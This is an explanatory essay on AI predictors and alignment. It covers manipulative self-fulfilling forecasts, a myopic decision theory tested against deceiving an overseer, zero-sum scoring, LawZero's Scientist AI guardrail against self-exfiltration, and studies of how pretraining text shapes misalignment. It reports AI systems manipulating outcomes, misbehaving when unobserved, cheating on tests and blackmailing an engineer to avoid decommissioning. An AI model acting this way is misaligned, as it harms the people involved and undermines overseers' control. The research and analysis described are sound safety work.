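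Even a model trained on no recent text has evidence of one recent fact, its own existence. Its size and design may also be evidence about the years since its training data end. If the prompt describes a disaster that destroyed the chip factories, the model might still steer its account toward a world in which someone builds that model. It would then be predicting the kind of AI that users wanted to leave out. Hubinger and colleagues think this might be tolerable if the predictions were self-fulfilling only in the imagined world, but some could also be self-fulfilling in the real one.

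A model can also favour self-fulfilling predictions when its own answer can't affect the outcome but the answers of similar models could have. Suppose someone asks a new model about the stock market in 2025, when earlier models with much the same training were advising investors. The new model's answer can't affect those investors. But if the model treats its answer as evidence of what the earlier models said, predicting a fall makes a fall in 2025 look more likely. It could then favour a self-fulfilling answer as if those investors would read it.

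### Treating other people's choices as fixed

If no question is entirely safe, developers could try to change how the predictor chooses. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. The 2021 online essay *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes a "lonely" version, which ignores any effect that passes through someone else's decision or the agent's own later decisions.

The agent works from a diagram of causes and effects. Before choosing an action, it cuts the last link on every path from that action to another decision. It then replaces each cut link with a fixed guess about what it will do, and expects everyone else to respond to the guess.

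In the strike example, a predictor that used ordinary causal decision theory to minimize squared error would announce 0%. Suppose a lonely predictor's fixed guess is that it will announce 80%. The workers would respond to 80% with a 60% chance of a strike. The predictor treats that chance as settled whatever it announces, so it announces 60%. It has no reason to distort the number, but it is still wrong, because announcing 60% makes the true chance 50%. Only a fixed guess of 40% leads to the honest answer, which is also 40%. The method removes the motive for manipulation, but its accuracy depends on where the guess comes from, which the essay doesn't settle.

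The theory's main purpose was to prevent deception. In one of the essay's tests, an agent can't tell whether an overseer is watching. Misbehaving earns 1 point and ends the game if the overseer is there, and earns 4 points if not. A far-sighted agent has reason to behave well until it is unobserved. The lonely agent assumes that nothing it does can affect the overseer, so it misbehaves at every opportunity. This doesn't make it a better agent, but its developers would discover the misbehavior during training.

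All of this requires a diagram that labels the decision makers. If the agent represents a person as many small mechanisms, none of which counts as an agent, it cuts no links and is free to deceive that person. It can also change what other people's choices lead to. In one commenter's example, an agent swaps the wiring of two buttons without affecting which one you press, so you get the opposite of what you wanted.

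The theory also limits what a lonely agent can do. The agent has no reason to ask someone to open a door, because it assumes that asking can't change what they do. If a person decides its reward, it has no reason to prefer any action over another.

Another commenter, Joe, argued that the agent's picture of the world stops making sense. If its fixed guess gives a 10% chance that it burns your kite, then after burning the kite it must still be 90% confident that you can fly it. Defenders accepted this contradiction because it arises only when the agent chooses an action and doesn't change what the agent learns. They wanted to use such agents to simulate people's reasoning, which doesn't require influencing anyone. Joe replied that the agent might still delete itself to free up disk space, since it would assume that its future self would carry on as before.

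The kite problem matters less for a system that only outputs probabilities, because a forecast rarely takes away people's options. Getting a neural network to follow the decision theory is a greater obstacle. Hubinger and colleagues think it would be extremely hard to control which decision theory a predictor learns, and they aren't sure that a predictor has one.

### Scoring predictors against each other

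Another approach changes how predictors are scored, since they may try to raise their scores. The first step is to ask for a separate forecast for each action people might take in response. A hospital, for example, would ask for a patient's risk of death with extra care and without it. If the forecasts affect the patient only through the hospital's choice of care, neither can change the risk it estimates.

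The predictor can still influence the choice. Hudson describes an example from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm, in which a decision maker who wants a project to succeed chooses between project A, which succeeds 50% of the time, and project B, which succeeds 25% of the time. If the predictor is honest, the decision maker chooses A, and the predictor's expected logarithmic score is −0.69 (higher is better). If it claims that A succeeds only 20% of the time, the decision maker chooses B, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56. Othman and Sandholm proved that with a single predictor, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this and still let the decision maker always take their preferred action.

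Hudson's solution uses at least two predictors and subtracts the average score of the others from each predictor's score. Suppose the decision maker considers only the most favourable forecast for each project, then picks the project whose forecast is best. The table shows what happens to a predictor that misreports its forecast while the other reports truthfully.

| False forecast | Project chosen | Liar's own score | Rival's score | Liar's final score |
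|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| "A succeeds 20% of the time" | A | −0.92 | −0.69 | −0.22 |
| "B succeeds 90% of the time" | B | −1.75 | −0.56 | −1.19 |

Steering people toward an easily predicted project no longer helps a predictor, because it raises both predictors' scores by the same amount. Agreeing on a false prediction isn't stable either. If both predict that A succeeds 20% of the time, people choose B and both final scores are 0. Either predictor could then give A's true success rate, which would lead people to choose A. That predictor would gain 0.22 and the other would lose the same amount.

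Hudson's main theorem generalises this. It assumes finite lists of actions and outcomes, a decision maker with consistent preferences who follows the rule above, and two or more predictors that all know the true probabilities. Each predictor maximises its expected score, and the reports form an equilibrium if no predictor can raise its expected score by changing only its own report. Under these conditions, it is an equilibrium for every predictor to report the true probabilities, and the decision maker takes the best action in every equilibrium. Each predictor does strictly better by reporting the true probabilities for the action taken, and cannot gain by misreporting those for the other actions. Hudson also proves that only zero-sum scoring of this kind can achieve these results.

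The assumption that everyone knows the truth is important because two copies of one model may share a blind spot. They would then make the same mistake and both score 0, so training would not correct it. Hudson also considers a rule that picks an action on which the predictors disagree. In theory, this rule makes honesty strictly better for every action, but even slight random errors would make the choice of action random.

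The method also works only if people can list the actions through which a forecast affects the world. A hospital can do so for one patient, but a public forecast about a bank reaches thousands of depositors, and no one person chooses what they all do. Finally, the theorem covers only predictors whose sole goal is a good score, so it doesn't protect against a predictor with another goal.

In Hudson's experiments in a toy environment, training on the zero-sum score improved the forecasts and the decisions. It also removed manipulation that models had already learned, faster and more thoroughly than simply taking away the incentive to manipulate.

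### Separating what people claim from what is true

The most ambitious proposal, Scientist AI, would change what the model learns to predict. It centres on a predictor with no preference about the effects of its predictions. Scientist AI is a project of LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, launched in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million in philanthropic funding, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026). In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (July 2026), Bengio and 15 co-authors argued in detail that such a predictor would be safe.

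Ordinary pretraining teaches a model to reproduce people's aims and lies as well as their vocabulary. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, says Scientist AI is meant to replace "What would a human say next?" with "What is probably true?"

To make this possible, software would first rewrite the training text so that each claim is attributed to its source. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward would become a statement that the society's website made this claim in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements would enter the data as plain facts.

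A second trained component, the Explainer, then proposes possible causes for each record. If the record is someone's claim that $x$, the proposed causes must include "$x$ is true" and might also include "the author is selling something". The predictor assigns probabilities to these causes, and training adjusts the probabilities according to how well the causes explain the data as a whole.

Suppose a drug has a 50% chance of working. A careful laboratory would report success 90% of the time if the drug works and 10% if it doesn't, so a positive report raises the chance to 90%. The manufacturer would praise the drug either way, so its advertisements leave the chance at 50%, however many there are. An ordinary language model trained on thousands of those advertisements would learn to write more advertisements praising the drug.

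The predictor in this design still needs to know about human goals, because it can't explain a fraudster's letters without a model of fraud. Bengio and colleagues even argue that users could recover ordinary next-token prediction by asking it about statements of the form "the next token is …". But when someone asks whether a plan is dangerous, an ordinary predictor continues the conversation as some character would, and that character may have reasons to lie. The Scientist AI predictor would instead estimate the probability that the plan causes harm.

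LawZero's *The Scientist AI* compares the predictor to the laws of physics, which make an apple fall the same way no matter who is under the tree. Janus also compared ordinary language models to physics, but users of those models interact with the simulated characters. LawZero wants users to be able to query the predictor directly.

### Training without regard to consequences

The central requirement is that training must not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor based on what happens when people use its answers. This includes effects that someone only predicts or hopes for. The requirement rules out training on human approval, which LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* blames for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Developers may still add the observed effects of a forecast to the data for a new training run, as ordinary records.

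The predictor may still learn about the consequences of its own forecasts. To answer "What happens if we announce 40%?", it treats the announcement as an intervention, a change from outside that can affect the future but gives no information about the past. This also prevents the reasoning in the stock-market example, where a model used its own answer as evidence of what similar models had already output.

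Ordinary code around the predictor, called the scaffold, decides what to announce. It searches for a number that the predictor would still output given that the number will be announced. In the earlier newspaper example, the candidates are 10%, 60% and 90%, and the scaffold could use a written rule to choose the one least likely to ruin the bank. Someone still has to choose between the possible outcomes, but here people can read and audit the rule.

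Bengio and colleagues suggest that if no number passes the test, the scaffold could announce the one that comes closest. This can go badly wrong in the intensive care unit described earlier, where patients get extra care only if their predicted risk is above 70%. A forecast of 70% leads to a true risk of 90%, a gap of 20 points. Any higher forecast leads to a true risk of 20%, a gap of more than 50 points. The scaffold would therefore announce 70%, as a score-maximising predictor would, and 90% of the patients would die. The written rule would need to account for harm as well as accuracy.

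Bengio and colleagues also express their requirement as a symmetry. If two futures are equally likely given the past, swapping them should swap the predictor's answers and change nothing else. In one of their examples, a marker starts at 0 and moves left or right along a line, and the forecast influences which way it goes. If a symmetric predictor nudges the marker right at −3, it must nudge it left equally hard at 3, so it can't drive the marker to 5 from both positions. It could still drive the marker to 0, because pushing toward the middle from both sides is symmetric. How exactly this property relates to the plain ban on rewarding consequences is still an open question.

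### The guardrail

Before the scaffold releases an answer, it uses the predictor to estimate whether doing so would make a particular harm more likely. The designers choose the harm, which might be the system copying itself to an outside server or persuading its operators to turn off monitoring. The scaffold compares the log-odds of the harm (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that it happens to the probability that it doesn't) with and without the answer being released. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds by at least a set amount, the scaffold withholds it.

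For example, if the harm has a probability of 1 in 1,000 when the system stays silent and 2 in 1,000 when it answers, the log-odds rise by 0.69, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the answer. The same check could apply to actions proposed by a separate AI agent that is not fully trusted, which LawZero sees as the main near-term use.

Small risks could get past the guardrail one at a time. If each of 100 answers raised the log-odds by 0.1, a threshold of 0.5 would stop none of them. If the increases added up, a risk of one in a million would become about 2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the whole deployment, but they leave to future work how to divide it among individual answers.

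### A bound on dangerous predictors

Training is meant to produce the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach from the data. A real network will only approximate these probabilities, and some approximations might be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it with the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm over the whole deployment by more than the designers' limit.

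They sort all possible predictors into narrow bands according to their loss. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the networks have random initial parameters. $C$ is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band. Their theorem is that, at every step of training,

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

The proof is that the chance of a dangerous predictor within each band is at most $C \times R$, so the average over all the bands can't be higher. If $R$ were one in a trillion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a billion. If $C$ were a trillion instead, the bound would be 1 and would rule out nothing. The safety case therefore depends on the reasons for expecting both $C$ and $R$ to be small.

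The argument for a small $R$ is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, and assume that harming each user takes 100 wrong safety judgements. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors that made all 10,000 mistakes would be $10^{-20000}$.

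They offer this number only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the number depends almost entirely on assuming that the mistakes are independent. If 1% of predictors had learned to treat every calm, friendly message as safe, that single flaw could cause all 10,000 mistakes, and the share of dangerous predictors would be close to 1%. Such a broad flaw would probably raise the loss, but $R$ is the worst case over every band, including those with high loss.

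The argument for expecting a small $C$ is that training has no signal pointing toward harm, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. The lack of such a signal is the most valuable part of the design because it removes the rewards that most obviously encourage steering. But critics of predictors worry that such an accident could happen if a network developed a general habit of searching for ways to reach a goal because the habit helped it predict. That habit could then coordinate the network's mistakes. Bengio and colleagues reply that those mistakes would still have to form a rare pattern, which training penalises. The theorem doesn't establish whether training makes the pattern much more common in real networks than it is among random ones.

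Nobody can calculate $R$ or $C$ directly yet. Researchers could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but finding none wouldn't prove it. The paper also has a simpler result that doesn't depend on $C$ being small. With unlimited computing power, the predictor approaches the ideal reasoner, so it is safe in the limit if the ideal reasoner would be safe behind the guardrail. This result doesn't show that a predictor is safe when its training stops short of that limit, as all training does.

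### What the argument assumes and leaves open

The theorem itself needs only a limit on $C$. The wider case for an accurate and safe system depends on much more.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Software separates claims from facts correctly | A mislabelled claim enters training as a fact |
| Nobody has chosen the data or starting assumptions to steer the result | Someone selects true records that together lead to a harmful answer |
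| The causes at work in the past also govern the future | A new hazard has no useful precedent in the data |
| Facts explain much of what people write | In some subjects, people mostly repeat one another |
| Plain statements keep their intended meaning inside the predictor | "Safe" comes to mean "what people call safe" |
| Training carries no signal about consequences | Developers keep whichever version users prefer |
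| Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss, and training doesn't make them much more common | One flaw causes many errors, or training favours a harmful form of search |
| The ideal reasoner would be safe behind the guardrail | The data don't reveal the danger, or small risks add up |
| Staying silent is the cautious choice | A doctor needs an answer now |

Bengio and colleagues exclude several dangers from their claims. An honest predictor could still cause harm through ignorance or because someone misuses it. They don't show that an agent built around the predictor would be safe, or that the system could resist users who try to trick it. They also leave open what happens when several such predictors interact, so they don't solve the problem of rival models anticipating one another's forecasts.

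One objection is that a capable system with any lasting goal, even accuracy, will seek resources and resist shutdown. The reply is that the predictor can forecast such behaviour even if training never rewarded it for acting that way. It also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long scheme harder to carry out.

Another objection is that much of what people write is neither true nor false. For instance, Bengio and colleagues would record who said that torture is wrong, without having to decide whether moral claims can be true. But they don't promise that the predictor would find the right moral answers.

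A harder objection is that the model may have knowledge it doesn't reveal, as in the example of the diamond in the vault. Users of Scientist AI could ask whether the diamond is there, as well as what the camera will show. The Explainer would give reasons for an answer in ordinary language, and the predictor would have to assign them consistent probabilities. This covers only what the model can put into words, and Bengio and colleagues accept that the model might never reveal some of its knowledge.

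They answer the objection that useful AI has to run experiments and use tools by saying that the scaffold or a person can take those actions. This keeps the predictor out of the loop of actions and rewards, but it moves much of the safety problem into the scaffold, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### Critics and progress so far

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) claimed that Scientist AI would have no situational awareness and no persistent goals. One reader called this a stretch, arguing that a powerful system that forms hypotheses about the world will probably form some about itself, and that something equivalent to goals could arise wherever its picture of the world doesn't match reality. This could happen even if the system had no hidden aims and all its predictions were accurate. The 2026 paper drops part of the 2025 claim because its predictor has to model the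 effects of its own answers. It still maintains that modelling those effects is different from choosing answers because of them.

The September 2026 paper *AI Safety* supports the design as one layer of protection and recommends supplementing the predictor's judgements with independent checks. This seems wise because the predictor both gives the answers and judges whether they are safe, so one error could affect both an answer and the judgement of its safety.

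The design is still some way from a working system. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the software that separates claims from facts, but they have no finished algorithm for it. They don't plan to build the system from an existing language model, which would already have learned to imitate people, though they suggest training one further on the rewritten data as an early test of whether the method makes a model safer and better at reasoning. Be Giant reported in November 2026 that researchers were still building the system, which they aim to use as a guardrail for other AI.

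## How text about AI shapes the AI trained on it

A forecast about AI can come true because an AI system learns from it, much as a forecast of a bank run can come true because depositors read it and act on it. People write that AI systems will deceive their developers, a language model trained on this text learns to predict that AI characters will deceive, and its developers then have it play an AI character. AI safety researchers call the result self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned AI acts against what its developers want, for example by lying to them or resisting shutdown.

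When text about AI shapes the AI trained on it, the forecast that comes true is one people made, and nobody chooses a prediction for its effect. A predictor that completely ignored the effects of its predictions would learn the same expectation from the text, without looking for a fixed point, meaning a prediction that is accurate given its own effects.

If the assistant is a character that the model predicts, text about AI in the pretraining data is evidence of how that character behaves. Post-training adds a lot of evidence about one particular assistant, so it takes experiments to find out how much the earlier text still affects the model's predictions.

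### Four models that read different things about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared four models that differed only in their training text about AI. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was pretrained on about 500 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, software removed about 9% of the text, made up of most documents about AI along with those about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, which showed AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations for one model and misbehaving for the other. These documents were written as news articles, research papers, film summaries and so on, and explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

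Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test's 4,174 two-option questions from articles and textbook chapters on AI safety. In one question, an AI that is designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly pass on its own. The misaligned option always has some appeal, such as survival or more resources. The researchers told the model in the prompt that it was an AI and checked which option it chose.

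The researchers had generated invented documents about similar situations for 2,671 of the questions, roughly 2,800 of each kind per question, and none for the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before post-training.

| Text about AI | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
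| Ordinary, plus misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The second row is the best evidence about what people have written, because nobody wrote that text to match the test. Removing that text lowered the rate by 14 and 18 percentage points. The model can't just have been guessing for lack of knowledge about AI, since guessing would give a rate of 50%.

The added stories of misaligned AI had a weaker effect. They raised the rate by 6 points on the questions they matched and not at all on the others, so the model may have learned from them about particular situations rather than about AI in general. The stories of aligned AI had an effect on both sets of questions.

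A commenter on the online post of *Alignment Pretraining* guessed that much of the effect came from the similarity between the documents and the questions. Results on the questions without matching documents only partly address this objection, because those questions have the same format as the others and cover the same kinds of dilemma. Another experiment in the paper supports the commenter's guess. The researchers added 5,219 works of fiction with a kind AI written into them, including a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a loyal AI companion. These stories helped far less than the targeted documents, although they contained more tokens than the targeted documents used at the same stage. Tice and colleagues suggest that this is because most of the text in fiction is plot and scenery, or because models this small can't apply a lesson from a story to a question about deceiving developers.

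### A result that doesn't fit

All four models then received the same post-training, first on worked examples and then on pairs of better and worse answers. Tice and colleagues repeated the test with a system prompt that told each model to be helpful, honest and harmless. On the questions with matching documents, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about aligned AI.

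The model trained on extra stories of misaligned AI scored 21%, well below the ordinary model, though it should have scored higher if training on such stories simply made a model worse. Tice and colleagues also added the documents only near the end of pretraining, and got the expected result.

| When the model read the documents | Misaligned AI, before and after post-training | Aligned AI, before and after post-training |
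|---|---|---|
| Throughout pretraining | 51%, then 21% | 9%, then 9% |
| Only in the last tenth or so | 67%, then 42% | 6%, then 14% |
| Only in a short final stage | 74%, then 43% | 1%, then 9% |

The model in the top row was trained on about ten times as many invented tokens about misaligned AI as the others, yet it made misaligned choices half as often. One explanation is that long exposure to descriptions of deceptive AI makes a model easier to train away from deception. Tice and colleagues cite earlier research in which bad examples early in training made bad behaviour easier to remove later. But this model's misaligned choices had already dropped sharply before post-training, early in the final stretch of pretraining, while it was still being trained on misaligned documents at the same rate as before. Tice and colleagues have no explanation for that drop. They also trained only one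 model of each kind, so the result may be partly due to chance.

Post-training also shrank the effect of ordinary writing about AI. The model trained on almost none of it scored 28%, only 6 points below the ordinary model. Among models trained on the aligned documents throughout, removing that writing lowered the rate from 9% to 7%. Adding good examples did much more than removing bad ones, so these results give people little reason to stop writing about the risks of AI.

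The good examples didn't stop narrow training, such as on the insecure code described earlier, from making an assistant misbehave broadly. They also lowered scores on seven tests of general ability by an average of 2 to 4 percentage points.

### The same documents in a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Midtraining comes after the bulk of pretraining and before post-training. One copy of the model was trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about aligned AI, another was trained on the same number about misaligned AI, and a third skipped this stage. The researchers then trained all three to reason through problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects, rewarding correct answers. They left out safety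 training so that it wouldn't hide any effect of the documents.

On the two-choice questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, with the copy trained on text about aligned AI first. The gaps were smaller than those Tice and colleagues found, and all three copies did much better.

The order didn't hold in more realistic tests. The researchers ran seven chat tests, one using real ChatGPT conversations chosen because they tended to draw out deception. On five of the seven, the copies trained on aligned and misaligned documents did about equally well. The copy trained on aligned documents did better on a blackmail test, and the one trained on misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. Both did at least as well as the third copy on every chat test. In agent tests, which included programming tasks that a model could pass only by cheating,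 the three copies' average scores didn't differ significantly.

OpenAI's researchers suggest that training a model on stories about alignment failures, whether they end well or badly, makes the subject more prominent to the model, so that it learns good behaviour faster from later rewards. This would also help explain the 21% in the earlier study. They also raise the less welcome possibility that the documents made the models better at recognising a test.

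### Why the two studies disagree

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | About the size of o4-mini |
| When it read the documents | Throughout pretraining, or only late | After ordinary pretraining |
| Amount of invented text | About 5.5 billion tokens, or 500 million if late | About 340 million tokens |
| Post-training | Worked examples and paired answers, some about safety | Worked examples and rewards for reasoning, none about safety |
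| Tests | Two-choice questions | The same questions, plus chat and agent tests |

The amount of text probably isn't the main reason, because Tice and colleagues used only slightly more in their late-stage versions, and the misaligned documents still had a clear effect after post-training. The models and the post-training differed much more. OpenAI's copies also reasoned before they answered, so they could reject an answer that had at first seemed likely.

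The studies found an effect in the same direction on the one test they share. Their findings differ mostly because OpenAI ran tests that a 6.9-billion-parameter model is too weak to attempt. Tice and colleagues show that text about AI can, all else equal, change what a model predicts an AI will choose. OpenAI's experiment shows that adding such text late in training doesn't reliably change what a reasoning model does. It provides little evidence about the effect of text included from the start of pretraining, and it didn't remove any of the ordinary writing about AI from the training data.

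### Blackmail and science fiction

Anthropic found stronger effects in a realistic setting. In one test, an AI working through a company's email learns that a man named Kyle is about to decommission it and is having an affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, a longer account of the same research, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace this behaviour mainly to pretraining. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats. The researchers think the model treated the email scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters, most likely from science fiction.

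Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose that in a chat the model gives 98% weight to the trained assistant, which misbehaves 1% of the time, and 2% to a fictional AI, which misbehaves 60% of the time. The model then misbehaves in about 2.2% of chats. In the email scenario, where post-training has taught it little, it might weight the two equally and misbehave about 30% of the time. New stories that cut the fictional AI's rate from 60% to 20% would lower the model's rate in the email scenario to about 10%. In chats, the rate would fall only from 2.2% to 1.4%, a change that a test could easily miss.

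Kutasov and colleagues have two kinds of evidence for their account. In a related test, where the AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. They also trained models on new stories about AI systems with good values. Just 14 million tokens of these stories reduced misbehaviour significantly, though the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. A larger collection, which added documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written principles for Claude, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, models trained on the constitution documents still behaved better than models without that training after both went through reinforcement learning.

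This is good evidence that stories can improve an AI's behaviour, but weaker evidence that science fiction caused the blackmail. The stories could have helped even if the blackmail had another cause, and nobody retrained Claude without the science fiction to check.

The contrast with OpenAI's result may come from the later training. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which good stories could reinforce, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to problems that mostly had nothing to do with safety. Anthropic's documents also described Claude by name and in depth, whereas the earlier study's described many AI systems. Blackmail was the only chat test on which OpenAI's models trained on aligned documents did clearly better than those trained on misaligned ones.

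### Knowing how an AI should behave, and doing it

A model can learn how documents describe an AI without behaving that way itself. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (June 2026) describes an attempt to improve Gemini 3 Flash by training it on invented documents about a well-behaved Gemini. Early versions of the finetuned model could list the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Weeks of attempts failed, and some badly damaged the model's general abilities, but the documents eventually improved results on most of the safety tests.

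Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured how easily later training overrides the effect of such documents. They invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages, and trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter whatever the consequences. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the most profitable. In tests where the charter's choice was not the most profitable, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing just 164 of the examples with ones that put profit first lowered the rate to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

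They also replaced the worked examples with reinforcement learning on a smaller model. Without written reasoning, the charter documents made a difference of only 8 percentage points after this training, compared with 34 after worked examples. With written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still picked the cheaper crew. This resembles OpenAI's finding that the influence of documents fades after reward training. However, an invented charter may be easier to override than decades of writing about AI. Most of these results also come from a single training run.

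What a model has read can also change what it learns from later training. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), O'Brien, Young and colleagues had a 120-billion-parameter model read documents saying that AI systems misbehave in a special "quarantine" mode and behave well outside it. They then trained it to give dangerous advice while a system prompt said it was in that mode. Outside the mode, it gave such advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model trained with the same prompts but without the documents. The model had apparently treated the bad advice as a fact about the mode rather than about itself. The result didn't hold up reliably in models of 30 and 550 billion parameters, and simply telling the model during training to give harmful advice worked at least as well.

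Researchers also disagree about when to train a model on such text. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit from documents added late, but *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports the opposite for a different kind of text. It inserted short comments in the future assistant's voice into about 10% of the pretraining documents, each evaluating the preceding text against a written set of values. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on these comments from the start made better choices in moral dilemmas it had never seen, while one trained on them only at the end did not. The gap was 19 percentage points, up from about 4 in a smaller model trained on less text. Comments on every kind of subject may need more time to take effect than stories about an AI in the situation being tested. The advantage of early training also shrank when post-training used answers that didn't match the voice in the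 comments.

### A shared lake, and the people who use AI

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-32B on the original misaligned documents and had it fish in a simulated lake with four other agents. The remaining stock doubles every month up to a fixed limit, so the fish last only if the agents hold back. The fish lasted the full 12 months in all five runs with only the original model, and in none of the 15 runs with only the retrained model. With one retrained agent among four originals, they lasted in 5 of 15 runs.

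Training on documents can damage a model regardless of their subject, but that doesn't seem to explain this result, because 14 of 15 groups lasted when the one different agent was instead trained on documents about people using AI to help others. The documents about misaligned AI made the agent trained on them a worse partner, but they didn't turn it into the schemer they described. It hardly ever planned to deceive the other agents, and it often described its own catch as cooperative.

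The study's main experiment was about the user, the other character in a conversation. Kumar and colleagues trained copies of the model on documents that differed only in their account of why people use AI. The copy trained on documents about exploitative users inferred bad intentions from 78% of harmless requests, while the other copies did so for at most 2%. In a trust game, it had $10 and could send some to a partner who might return part of it. On average, it sent 8 cents to a person with a record of exploiting others and $7.19 to a random device with the same record. Its beliefs about users shifted even when such documents made up only 1% of the training tokens. AI companies regularly publish reports on how people misuse their products, and later models may learn what to expect of their users from those reports.

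### Could good stories backfire?

The online essay *Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that capable models will recognise invented stories as fakes, since nothing else in the training text refers to them. A model that realised its developers had planted the stories might come to play a paranoid character that distrusts the developers. In the comments, a defender of alignment pretraining replied that developers could tell the model that the stories are synthetic and why they wrote them. The defender also cited a 2025 study in which the apparent reliability of a source made little difference to how well synthetic documents worked.

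The essay's concern is speculative, and none of the experiments here found such a character. It would have been hard to detect, though, because a model that recognised planted stories might also recognise the tests. Telling the model the truth seems safer, and the stories Kutasov and colleagues used worked even though they were clearly fictional.

### An expectation is enough

None of this requires the predictor to have a goal. It learns how AI characters tend to behave because that helps it predict text, just as it learns the other character traits that *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found early in pretraining. When the model is trained on a novel, its expectations about AI characters affect only its loss. Once software connects it to an email account and tells it that it is the AI, the same expectations determine which emails it sends. If the model gives a 30% probability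 to the AI blackmailing Kyle, about 30% of runs will end in blackmail, even if no part of the network has a goal of avoiding shutdown.

A high rate of blackmail in a test is therefore weak evidence that a model has a hidden goal of its own. The remedy may be to change how the model predicts the character will behave, or to change which character it plays. The second is difficult, since Anthropic's models still gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" after training on documents about Claude's constitution.

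If safety research is to come from a pure predictor, as proposed, this is another reason to ask for the work of people rather than of AI systems. Even a predictor with no aims would simulate an AI system doing the research with whatever motives the training text made likely.
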